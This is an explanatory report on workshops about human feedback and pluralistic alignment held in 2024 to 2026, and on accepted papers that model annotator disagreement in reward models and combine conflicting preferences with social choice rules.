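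Saha (2024) sent the call for papers, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment Workshop, ICML, 2024*, to a machine learning mailing list. It listed three guiding questions: how to model human feedback, how to learn from diverse feedback, and how to keep a system aligned when the model of the human is wrong. Its nine topics included computational social choice (with preference aggregation as the example), learning from demonstrations (working out what people want by watching what they do), robotics, behavioural economics and cognitive science.

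For operations research, the organisers gave the example of assortment selection, the problem of choosing which products to offer when each one affects how well the others sell. This bears directly on reward models. When engineers extend the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, it implies that a new option takes customers from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Suppose half of a café's customers order tea and half order coffee, and the café adds a second, almost identical coffee. The formula predicts a third of the orders for each drink, but in practice the two coffees would mostly split the coffee drinkers, and tea would keep about half. The same problem arises when a chatbot gives two nearly identical answers, though retailers encountered it much earlier.

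The invited speakers' fields roughly matched the abstract. Procaccia had already applied social choice to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which he co-wrote. Liu, who uses experiments to study economic behaviour, was the closest match to the behavioural side of the invitation. Hadfield-Menell and Lindner came from AI alignment. The panel was less mixed: all four members worked in machine learning, two of them at large technology companies.

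ICML also scheduled a workshop called Next Generation of AI Safety for the same hours, which gave people interested in AI safety another option. It had nine organisers and a programme on AI agents, personalised chatbots and dangerous capabilities. A third workshop that day was meant to bring theorists and experimentalists in reinforcement learning closer together.

### Vancouver, July 2025

Kleine Buening was the only organiser to return for the second human-feedback workshop, on 18 July 2025. His five new co-organisers included Krause, who works on learning algorithms, and Dragan, who works on robots and other systems that infer what people want. Nobody on the new team specialised in social choice.

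The organisers also changed the abstract for ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*. They invited experts in machine learning, behavioural psychology, economics and, for the first time, cognitive science, but no longer mentioned computational social choice. They widened the subject to "human (and AI) feedback mechanisms".

The organisers kept computational social choice in the call for papers of the ICML Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (2025), where it was ninth of ten topics. It had been sixth of nine the year before. The emailed version of the 2025 call, *ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* (Kleine Buening, 2025), listed it seventh of nine, ahead of behavioural economics and cognitive science, so the order evidently wasn't a ranking. The simplest explanation for the missing words in the abstract is that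 Xia had left and the people who wrote the new text named the fields they knew best.

The 2025 line-up matched its workshop's abstract less closely than the Vienna line-up had matched its own. None of the 13 organisers, speakers and panellists works mainly in cognitive science or behavioural psychology. Parreira and Luebbers come closest, because they study how people work with robots, and that research relies on behavioural experiments. Hadfield, who trained as an economist and a lawyer, represented economics.

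The four invited talks lasted 35 minutes each, and their titles show what the organisers had in mind:

- Luebbers: "Explainable Decision Support and Justification for Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams"
- Hadfield: "Alignment is social: lessons from human alignment for AI"
- Pyatkin: "The Limits of Preferences: Navigating Human-AI Feedback Tradeoffs in Alignment"
- Jaques: "Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning"

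Two of the four titles refer to people living in groups or differing from one another, but neither mentions combining their preferences into one result. Jaques's title pairs pluralism with personalisation, which avoids the problem of a collective decision by giving different users different behaviour.

Seven contributed talks of 15 minutes, two poster sessions and a 55-minute panel filled the rest of the day. The organisers had announced Hadfield for the panel, but ICML's *Panel* (2025) lists Casper, Zhou, Radanovic and Jaques. All four are machine learning researchers, as were the panellists in Vienna.

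AI feedback was the other new element. Kleine Buening's email added a fourth guiding question, how to learn from synthetic feedback, and changed "misspecified human models" to "misspecified feedback models". In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator and judges which of two answers is better. Developers like it because it is cheap and fast, but it makes disagreement harder to see. If 60 annotators prefer one answer and 40 prefer another, the split is visible in the data. If one model does all the judging, the data contain only that model's judgments, and its training and instructions determine which group's preference it follows. Social choice applies just as much in this case, but engineers have less reason to notice it.

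Social choice theorists still took part in the workshop in 2025 as authors, but the organisers no longer gave their field a place among the speakers. One accepted poster was on mechanism design for human feedback, and Heitzig and Holliday, two of the three organisers of the Berkeley meeting, were among the 22 authors of another.

### Pluralistic Alignment at NeurIPS

Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they had accepted 56 of 204 workshop proposals, or 27%. They recruited 189 reviewers, and nearly every proposal received at least two reviews. They wrote that they could not accept all of the many strong proposals about large language models. Pluralistic Alignment was accepted, which is decent evidence that reviewers at a leading conference thought the subject worth a day. It doesn't show that they considered the subject mainstream, because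 the selectors also wanted to balance established and emerging topics.

The workshop ran from 9:00 to 17:30 on Saturday 14 December 2024. Of its nine organisers, three worked in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three in human-computer interaction. The team had no economist, philosopher or social choice theorist. Gordon had also co-written the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues.

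The organisers invited some speakers from outside their own fields. NeurIPS lists a *Keynote Talk* by each of Mitchell, Lazar (2024) and Bernstein (2024). Lazar, a philosopher who works on computing and AI safety, spoke on "Philosophical Foundations for Pluralistic Alignment", according to Stone's *NeurIPS Keynote* (2025). Bernstein, like three of the organisers, studies how people interact with computers.

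In the abstract that NeurIPS (2024) published with the schedule, the organisers described existing alignment methods as insufficient for the "vast space of complex – and often conflicting – real-world values". They wanted new methods for multi-objective alignment (training a system towards several goals at once) and proposed to draw on "governance and consensus-building practices". They expected technical work on collecting datasets, developing algorithms and designing how people interact with AI systems. They promised experts "from various fields" without naming any.

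"Governance and consensus-building" is close to social choice but differs from it. A consensus-builder tries to bring people closer to agreement, for example by having them talk or by drafting a statement that most of them can accept. A social choice theorist usually takes people's preferences as fixed and asks which rule should combine them. If 60 people want one answer and 40 want another, a consensus-builder looks for a third answer, while a social choice theorist looks for a fair way to choose between the two. The organisers' wording leaned towards consensus-building.

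The abstract for the 2024 NeurIPS pluralism workshop never used the term "social choice", but the organisers chose a paper on the subject, "Representative Social Choice: From Learning Theory to AI Alignment", for a contributed talk. "Toward Democracy Levels for AI" was another of the contributed talks. In this respect the workshop did more for social choice than the 2025 human-feedback workshop, none of whose seven contributed talks had social choice in the title.

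The human-feedback and pluralism workshops also had many people in common. Procaccia, Niekum, Jaques and Pyatkin all had papers accepted at NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*. Procaccia had been a speaker and Niekum an organiser in Vienna five months earlier, and Jaques and Pyatkin would speak in Vancouver the following July. One of the NeurIPS papers, on how to aggregate preferences selectively, also returned as a poster in 2025 with the same three authors.

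As in Vienna, other workshops competed for the audience. On the same Saturday, Sap also co-organised the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop with Krueger, Pyatkin and nine others. Another group ran a workshop on Behavioral Machine Learning, which asked how to turn findings about human behaviour into computational models. This was almost the same as the first of the two problems that the human-feedback organisers had set out in Vienna, so a psychologist at NeurIPS that day would probably have gone there. A third workshop dealt with fairness in algorithms. The narrow mix of disciplines at Pluralistic Alignment may partly reflect that neighbouring subjects had their own workshops.

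### Why there was no edition in 2025, and what happened in 2026

The next Pluralistic Alignment workshop took place at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026. Its title, *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, shows that the December 2024 event was the first and that there was no edition under this name in 2025.

Other events that year also covered the subject. In April 2025 Hua Shen and colleagues ran a workshop at ICLR in Singapore on bidirectional human-AI alignment, which covers both how people adapt to AI and how developers adapt AI to people. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, a survey by Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, lists it with the NeurIPS workshop among the dedicated events. In December 2025 NeurIPS hosted a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), in which Gordon taught a part on "Pluralistic and Collective Alignment". The other parts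 covered value alignment, the evaluation and oversight of AI systems, and a safety proposal by Yoshua Bengio. Tutorials are part of the conference's own teaching programme, so by then its selectors evidently accepted pluralism as a standard part of alignment.

Wan, Sap, Kang and Zhang, four of the nine organisers from 2024, also organised the 2026 workshop in Seoul. Gordon returned as a speaker. The new organisers were JinYeong Bak of Sungkyunkwan University, Yohan Jo of Seoul National University, and Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Kshitish Ghate of the University of Washington. Sorensen was the lead author of the roadmap that defined the field's terms, and Jiang was a co-author. By the rule used in the table, seven of the nine organisers in 2026 work mainly on natural language processing and two on human-computer interaction. None of the three machine learning researchers from 2024 returned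 as organisers.

In *Pluralistic AI* (2026), the organisers of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop announced four keynote speakers: Gordon, Alice Oh of KAIST, Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon. Oh works between natural language processing and computational social science and collaborates with social scientists on politics, education and history, according to *Our invited speakers and panelists*. Kasirzadeh is a philosopher whose single-author paper *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) was part of the 2024 workshop. For the panel, the organisers named Jenny Ni of Google, Naman Goyal of Google DeepMind and Wei Xu of Georgia Tech, and said more people would join.

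The organisers also received so many submissions that they adopted the main conference's rule that at least one author of every paper had to agree to review for the workshop. They didn't give the number of submissions, but organisers don't usually impose that rule unless they are short of reviewers.

The 2026 abstract closely follows the 2024 one, with a few changes. "Experts from various fields" became experts from "AI safety, political philosophy, social science, and human-computer interaction", and "dataset collection" became "preference elicitation and dataset collection". Elicitation means finding out what people want, and economists and social choice theorists use the same word for this. The organisers also added "multi-stakeholder optimization", which means searching for the system that works best for several groups at once. These additions bring the language a little closer to the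 theorists', but the abstract still doesn't mention social choice, and neither does the call for papers.

The call sorts its topics by discipline:

| Heading in the 2026 call | Topics closest to social choice |
| --- | --- |
| Philosophy | Definitions and frameworks for pluralistic alignment |
| Machine learning | Training methods; handling disagreement between annotators |
| Human-computer interaction | Using existing surveys of human values in AI design |
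| Social sciences | Achieving consensus; different forms of aggregation |
| Policy studies | Democratic processes for bringing in diverse values on a large scale |
| Applications | Case studies such as hate speech |

The organisers listed "different forms of aggregation", which anyone who studies voting rules would recognise as their own subject, under social sciences, next to measuring the social impact of AI. They put training algorithms under machine learning. Conitzer's group had argued for almost the opposite arrangement, since they treat aggregation as a step in training that engineers should design openly. A list of topics has to put each one somewhere, and the organisers also welcomed any paper broadly relevant to pluralistic alignment. But a machine learning researcher who read only the topics under machine learning would learn that annotators disagree without learning that there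 is a theory of what to do about it.

The human-feedback organisers invited social choice theorists more directly. They listed computational social choice in both years' calls and gave preference aggregation as the example on the workshop's own pages, though one year's abstract did not mention the field.

Workshops on pluralism have since become more common at language conferences. PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) invited work on disagreement between people as a signal of their culture, social position and experience, for an event at EMNLP in Budapest in October 2026. According to PlurVA-LLM's *Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), that workshop, scheduled for 10 November 2026 at AACL-IJCNLP in Hengqin, China, set a shared task on whether models can make value judgements that fit local norms in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka.

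## How did the accepted papers measure and model disagreement between people?

Papers at all three workshops repeatedly addressed disagreement between the people who give feedback. Some authors measured how often annotators disagree and looked for the reasons. Others designed reward models that represent several opinions about an answer instead of giving it one score. Most of them objected to the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a dissenting choice as random error.

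### Why annotators disagree

Developers often have several people judge each pair of answers and then keep only the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this practice on feedback that other teams had collected. They released the individual judgements behind two such datasets and presented their analysis at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment workshop.

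In the first dataset, MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In the second, HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The team counted a one-point gap between two answers as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. HelpSteer2's public release had only about 10,000 pairs because its makers left out those with high disagreement.

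Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers "diverging" if the annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three authors then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

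| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | How much expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
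| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that people missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

For example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and annotators disagreed about which was better. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities in prose and the other showed a command prompt ready for input, both of which are reasonable interpretations of the request.

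The researchers conclude that more than 75% of disagreements come from people's own preferences rather than mistakes. That figure is probably too high for disagreement in general, because the definition of "diverging" excludes pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference, where people are most likely to be wavering. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations of why other people disagreed, and the three labellers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But errors would have to be several times as common as the researchers found for "random noise" to describe these data well.

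The most common cause of disagreement is the length of replies, and most of the other causes are also matters of taste. A chatbot that adapts to each user can satisfy both people who want short replies and people who want long ones. Disagreements about refusals are harder to settle this way, because someone who thinks a model should refuse a request may want it to refuse everyone who makes that request.

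### What reward models do with a split opinion

An ideal reward model would give two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better, and clearly different scores when everyone agrees. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs.

On HelpSteer2, one of these models learned to predict the majority's helpfulness scores. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 when annotators disagreed and 1.34 when some strongly preferred each answer, so the model favored one answer more strongly when the disagreement was sharper.

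Bradley–Terry models behaved similarly, even when the team fitted them to every annotator's choice instead of only the majority's. Fitting every choice made the model less confident about everything, although in theory it should help, since a 60–40 split implies a score difference of only 0.41. On MultiPref, the average predicted chance that the favoured answer wins fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, but the model still couldn't tell contested pairs from agreed ones.

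The team used AUROC to measure how well the models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. Here, AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models, from Skywork and NVIDIA, scored 0.49 and 0.40.

The team's alternative gives each answer a bell curve of possible scores. If two answers' scores differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts that an annotator will call a tie. From 0.5 to 1.5 it predicts a slight preference for the higher-scoring answer, and above that a significant one. Suppose answer A leads B by 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25, about half of annotators should call a tie and half should slightly prefer A. If it is 1.5, about a quarter should significantly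 prefer A, a quarter slightly prefer A, a quarter call a tie, and a quarter prefer B. A's average lead is the same in both cases, but annotators favor opposite answers only in the second. The team trained the model to match the shares of annotators who gave each verdict.

This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The models predicted individual choices about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models, at 66% and 68%. An earlier version of the idea, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, scored 0.55 and 0.57 but predicted choices much less accurately. The best result was 0.65, from a model that predicts what share of annotators will give each score from 1 to 5. That is useful, but the model still ranks the wrong pair first about a third of the time.

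The same problem affects evaluation. Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others. With a standard prompt, the judge picked a winner in 74% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model designed to refuse whenever some users think it should will therefore get lower scores.

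Zhang and colleagues propose using their reward models to find divisive prompts, then removing them from general benchmarks. They ranked the prompts in one benchmark, WildBench, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Removing such prompts would be fairer to cautious models, but developers would then need a separate test of how models handle contested requests.

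In *The Limits of Preferences*, an invited talk at the 2025 human-feedback workshop, Pyatkin, who co-wrote the paper, also argued that annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints.

### When the answers are too alike

People can only show that they disagree if they have different answers to choose from. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, annotators can't express this difference by choosing among them.

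*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a contributed talk at the 2025 human-feedback workshop, tested how common this is. Most of the researchers worked at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts in their own language, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of a Llama 3.3 model.

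Most of the prompts covered two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Choosing a secular answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and a person's score was the average of their choices. The researchers scored self-expression the same way. In every country people's scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

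The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

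The 41% is the share of people who scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer and so measures which values people lean towards, not how satisfied they are. The result is still good evidence that the models' default answers are much more uniform than people's preferences.

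Developers usually try to get variety by sampling, or asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across models, a set of four answers produced this way included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival one 30% of the time. More randomness in the wording didn't reliably produce more variety in the values. The team then asked one model for all the answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%, though the instruction named none of the four values. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

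They also tested whether the extra variety helps training. They took the prompts from PRISM, a dataset whose annotators they considered the most diverse available, and prepared three sets of answers: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model, which had to differ from one another. For each set, GPT-4o picked the answers closest to a chosen value, and the team trained models on those picks with four different methods. Models trained on ordinary samples beat their original versions at expressing the chosen value only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on negatively correlated samples won about 70% to 90% of the time. The negatively correlated samples also worked better for training than PRISM's samples from 21 models.

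GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a value from the data, but not that people who hold that value would be happier with the result. GPT-4o also decides what counts as "diverse values", and it may write a caricature of a religious reply that religious people wouldn't choose.

The team used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset. The abstract of the workshop talk, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, reported almost 200,000 comparisons, and the later paper reports 233,319, from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see how opinion splits on a single question. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which helps researchers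 model individuals.

### PAL: people as points in a space

Teams that built reward models for the 2024 workshops didn't have this dataset, and most of the disagreeing users in their experiments are artificial. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) starts from an idea that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. Options and people occupy the same space, and a person prefers whichever option is nearer to their own ideal point. The University of Wisconsin–Madison team presented the work at both 2024 workshops, using the title *Modeling the Plurality of Human Preferences via Ideal Points* in Vienna.

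Suppose people judge answers only by length, on a scale from 0 (one line) to 10 (several pages). Given one answer at 2 and another at 9, a person whose ideal length is 3 prefers the first, and a person whose ideal is 9 prefers the second. A single score for each answer cannot represent both preferences, but an ideal point for each person can.

A real space has many unlabeled dimensions. PAL takes the numerical description that an existing model computes for each prompt and answer, and trains a small network to transform it so that distances match people's choices. Fitting a separate ideal point for everyone would require a lot of data on each person and wouldn't predict the choices of newcomers, so PAL treats each person as a weighted average of a few prototypes. For example, if the prototypes are at 0 and 10, a person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is at 3.

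Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute each person's ideal point from their current weights, which start out random.
2. Measure the distance from that point to each of the two answers.
3. Adjust the network, the prototypes and the weights so that the answer each person chose comes out nearer.

For a new user, the network and prototypes stay fixed, and only the user's weights are learned, from a few comparisons. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, since the same person may want a short answer about the weather and a long one about a contract.

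PAL predicted choices accurately when the disagreement was artificial. In one test, the team put colour filters on pairs of AI-generated images and created two groups of users with different favourite colours. At one mixture of filtered and unfiltered pairs, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a reward model that assumes everyone has the same taste. In another test, simulated users had up to six interests, such as art or mathematics, and said whether they agreed with various statements. Accuracy rose to 100% as the number of prototypes approached the true number of groups.

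The number of prototypes made almost no difference when PAL predicted real annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. It predicted 59.3% of choices correctly with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. PAL attributes this to the data, because the summary project had given its labellers strict criteria and kept those who agreed with the researchers. In the image dataset, Pick-a-Pic, different users who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

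This fits with HelpSteer2, which also left out the most contested pairs. Another possible explanation is that the Reddit data contains differences that PAL had too little data to find. In PAL's simulations, several prototypes did worse than one when there were too few comparisons per person.

PAL's most practical advantage may be its small size. On the Reddit data, it trained only 594,000 parameters and came within about two percentage points of a personalised method that needs a fine-tuned model with six billion. On image pairs outside its training data, it predicted 70.0% of choices, against 68.0% for PickScore, a much larger model, though this gain doesn't depend on modelling disagreement.

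The PAL paper notes that its method can't represent anyone who falls outside the range of its prototypes. With prototypes at 0 and 10, for example, it can't represent someone whose ideal is 12. The paper suggests adding prototypes over time, but leaves this to later work.

### A distribution over verdicts

In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, a paper at the 2024 human-feedback workshop, Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a reward model that predicts what share of a crowd would give each of six verdicts on an answer, without tracking individuals. Each verdict has a fixed reward.

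| Verdict | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful and harmless | 1 |
| Neutral and harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, but harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, but harmful | −1 |
| Neutral and harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful and harmful | −3 |

The method updates the shares when a new opinion arrives. The paper calls this a Bayesian update, but the formula is a running average. Suppose six of ten people find an answer helpful and harmless, three find it neutral and harmless, and one finds it unhelpful but harmless. The shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the average reward is 0.65. If an eleventh person calls the answer unhelpful and harmful, the first three shares fall to 55%, 27% and 9%, and the new verdict gets 9%. The average reward drops to 0.32 because the table penalises harm heavily. The update is also meant for people who change their minds, but the formula adds the new verdict without removing the old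 one, so it counts such a person twice.

Models that predict what share of people will give each verdict are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which depends only on how much probability the model gave to the verdicts people chose. Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. Two models get the 90% right, but one predicts that the other 10% will find the answer unhelpful but harmless, and the other predicts that they will find it unhelpful and harmful. Cross-entropy penalises both models equally, though the second is further from the truth.

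Li and colleagues use a transport loss, which measures the smallest total change needed to turn the predicted shares into the true ones. Moving people from one verdict to another adds the share moved times the difference between the two rewards. The first model's loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the second's is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

The rewards therefore determine which mistakes the loss penalizes. "Not helpful, but harmless" and "helpful, but harmful" both have a reward of −1, so the loss would be zero even if a model predicted that everyone would choose the first and everyone chose the second. Giving the two verdicts different rewards would fix this, but someone would have to decide which is worse.

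One paper had no data from real crowds. Instead, a commercial language model estimated how people would judge each answer in 12,000 pairs from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, then played various characters to supply further opinions. The researchers trained a small reward model on the results and used it to train three language models.

In the main test of the largest of these models, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, judges chose the best of five answers to prompts from a different source. The answers came from the untrained model, a version trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and three versions of the new method with different losses. Human judges chose the transport-loss version 29.7% of the time and the Bradley–Terry version 17.0%, compared with the 20% expected from random picks. A language model judging in the roles of a teenager, a politician, an artist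 and other characters also chose the transport-loss version most often.

The version that predicts shares with ordinary cross-entropy loss won 17.8% of the human judgements, about the same as Bradley–Terry. When the language model played an artist, this version won 10.8%, against 25.5% for Bradley–Terry. So modelling the spread of opinion wasn't enough to produce the gain, and the choice of loss mattered more. Since a language model supplied all the training opinions, the experiment also can't show that the method captures real disagreement.

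### Inferring a person from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes the third method, which learns about each user separately. The University of Washington team presented it at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment workshop and, the same week, at the main NeurIPS conference. Jaques, one of the paper's two senior authors, later spoke at the 2025 human-feedback workshop.

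The method has two parts. An encoder takes a few of one person's past choices and produces a list of numbers, z, that summarises what the person seems to want. More precisely, it produces a range of plausible values for z, which is wide when the choices reveal little. A reward model then scores answers for that person. The formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with z added:

P(a preferred to b, given z) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b, z) − r(a, z)))

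Nobody tells the system what z means, so the two parts have to learn it together. The training objective has two terms:

average of log P(observed choice, given z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards the model for predicting a person's choices from the z the encoder inferred. In the second, q(z) is the encoder's estimate, p(z) is a fixed starting distribution shared by everyone, and KL measures how far apart they are. This term discourages the encoder from inferring more about someone than their choices support. The data must show which choices came from the same person, but they don't need to include the person's age, politics or country.

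Comparisons between answers determine only the difference between their scores, so the scale can vary a lot from person to person. This makes it hard to train one system for everybody. One paper replaced each raw score with the average chance that the answer would beat others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

They compared the method with a Bradley–Terry model and with Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, which learns a spread of scores for each answer. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly with the small language model GPT-2.

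| Test | Bradley–Terry | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, contested pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Helpfulness or honesty, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four qualities, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

In the pets test, two simulated users rank four animals, agreeing on the best and the worst but not on the order of the middle two. A Bradley–Terry model gets about 95% of all pairs right but fails on most of the pairs the users disagree about, so high overall accuracy can hide this failure. The users in the other two tests are built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers on four qualities. In the two-user version, one user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. With the larger Llama 2 model, variational preference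 learning reached 76.4% accuracy on this test, compared with 47.2% for the Bradley–Terry model.

The baselines could do little better than 50% on the two-user test because it included only pairs on which the users disagreed, so any fixed ranking of the answers is right for one user and wrong for the other. The test shows that the encoder can use two to eight answers to tell two kinds of people apart, but not how much this would help with a real population, where people agree on many things. The drop from 75% to 61% with four users suggests that the task gets harder quickly as the variety of people grows.

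The method is fairly robust to careless answers. It still beat the baselines with a quarter of a user's choices flipped, and it matched Bradley–Terry with half flipped, when the choices carry no information. Because the encoder's estimate includes its uncertainty, the system can also pick the most informative questions for a new user, which halved the number of questions needed in a simulated robot task. The paper lists the lack of realistic data as a main limitation, along with the need for new users to answer questions from a fixed set.

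Personalisation became more common at the next human-feedback workshop. ICML lists six posters in 2025 with some form of the word in their titles. One of them, LoRe, describes each person's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, much as PAL does with its prototypes.

### From predicting preferences to choosing an answer

None of these methods settles what a single system should do when its users want incompatible things. Poddar and colleagues write that their work "does not aim to reconcile the diversity", and the Community Alignment paper calls learning diverse preferences an "intermediate step". Li's method does produce one behaviour for everyone, but it does so by averaging the rewards in a table that the authors wrote themselves.

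Personalisation can avoid the problem when people care only about their own conversations. One of the contested prompts in MultiPref is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other offers some. A personalised chatbot would give each user the answer they prefer, so those who prefer the second would get advice on hitting animals. Annotators who preferred the first probably don't want anyone to get that advice.

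Even if a reward model predicted everyone's ranking perfectly, majority rule and the Borda count could still pick different winners, and the predictions would give no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

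## How did the accepted papers combine conflicting preferences?

A handful of accepted papers dealt with how one system should act on conflicting preferences once it has predicted them. Three analysed or proposed rules for combining preferences. Two others studied how to get people to report their preferences honestly, since even a good rule gives bad results when the reports are false.

### Choosing for everyone from a sample

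Dai and Fleisig pointed out that annotators, unlike the voters in most theorems, judge only a few of the options. A developer may have 10,000 comparisons from a few hundred people, and the model will answer millions of prompts for people who gave no feedback. In *Representative Social Choice*, which won the Best Paper award at the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment workshop, Qiu (2024) studied how far one can trust a decision based on such a sample.

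The set-up has three parts:

- **Issues.** An issue is a question with a fixed list of options. In RLHF it is a prompt with two answers, and the question is which answer is better.
- **The sample.** The developer repeatedly draws an issue at random, with important issues more likely to come up, and records what one randomly chosen person thinks about it.
- **The candidates.** A candidate is a complete list of positions, one for every issue. For a language model, the candidates are the behaviours that training can produce.

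When each issue has two options, Qiu's majority vote picks the candidate that agrees with the largest share of the sampled opinions. The result can differ from holding a separate vote on each issue, because there may be no candidate that holds the majority position on every issue.

Qiu's rule can also give a different result from a Bradley–Terry fit. In the earlier example, 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Each pair of answers is an issue, and each possible ranking is a candidate. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 220 of the 300 pairwise opinions, and B, A, C agrees with 200. Qiu's rule therefore puts A first, but the Bradley–Terry model puts B first.

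A candidate chosen using a sample of opinions may fit the sample much better than it fits the population. Suppose there are nine yes-or-no issues, 60% of the population says yes on each, and a developer collects three opinions per issue. If the candidates include every combination of positions, the rule picks the sample's majority position on each issue, which is the population's minority position 35% of the time. On average, the winner agrees with 76% of the sampled opinions but only 53% of the population's. If the only candidates are "yes to everything" and "no to everything", the rule picks "yes to everything" 86% of the time. The winner then agrees on average with 61% of the sampled opinions and 57% of the population's, close to the best possible 60%.

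Qiu's main theorem gives the sample size n that keeps this gap small:

n ≥ (c / ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

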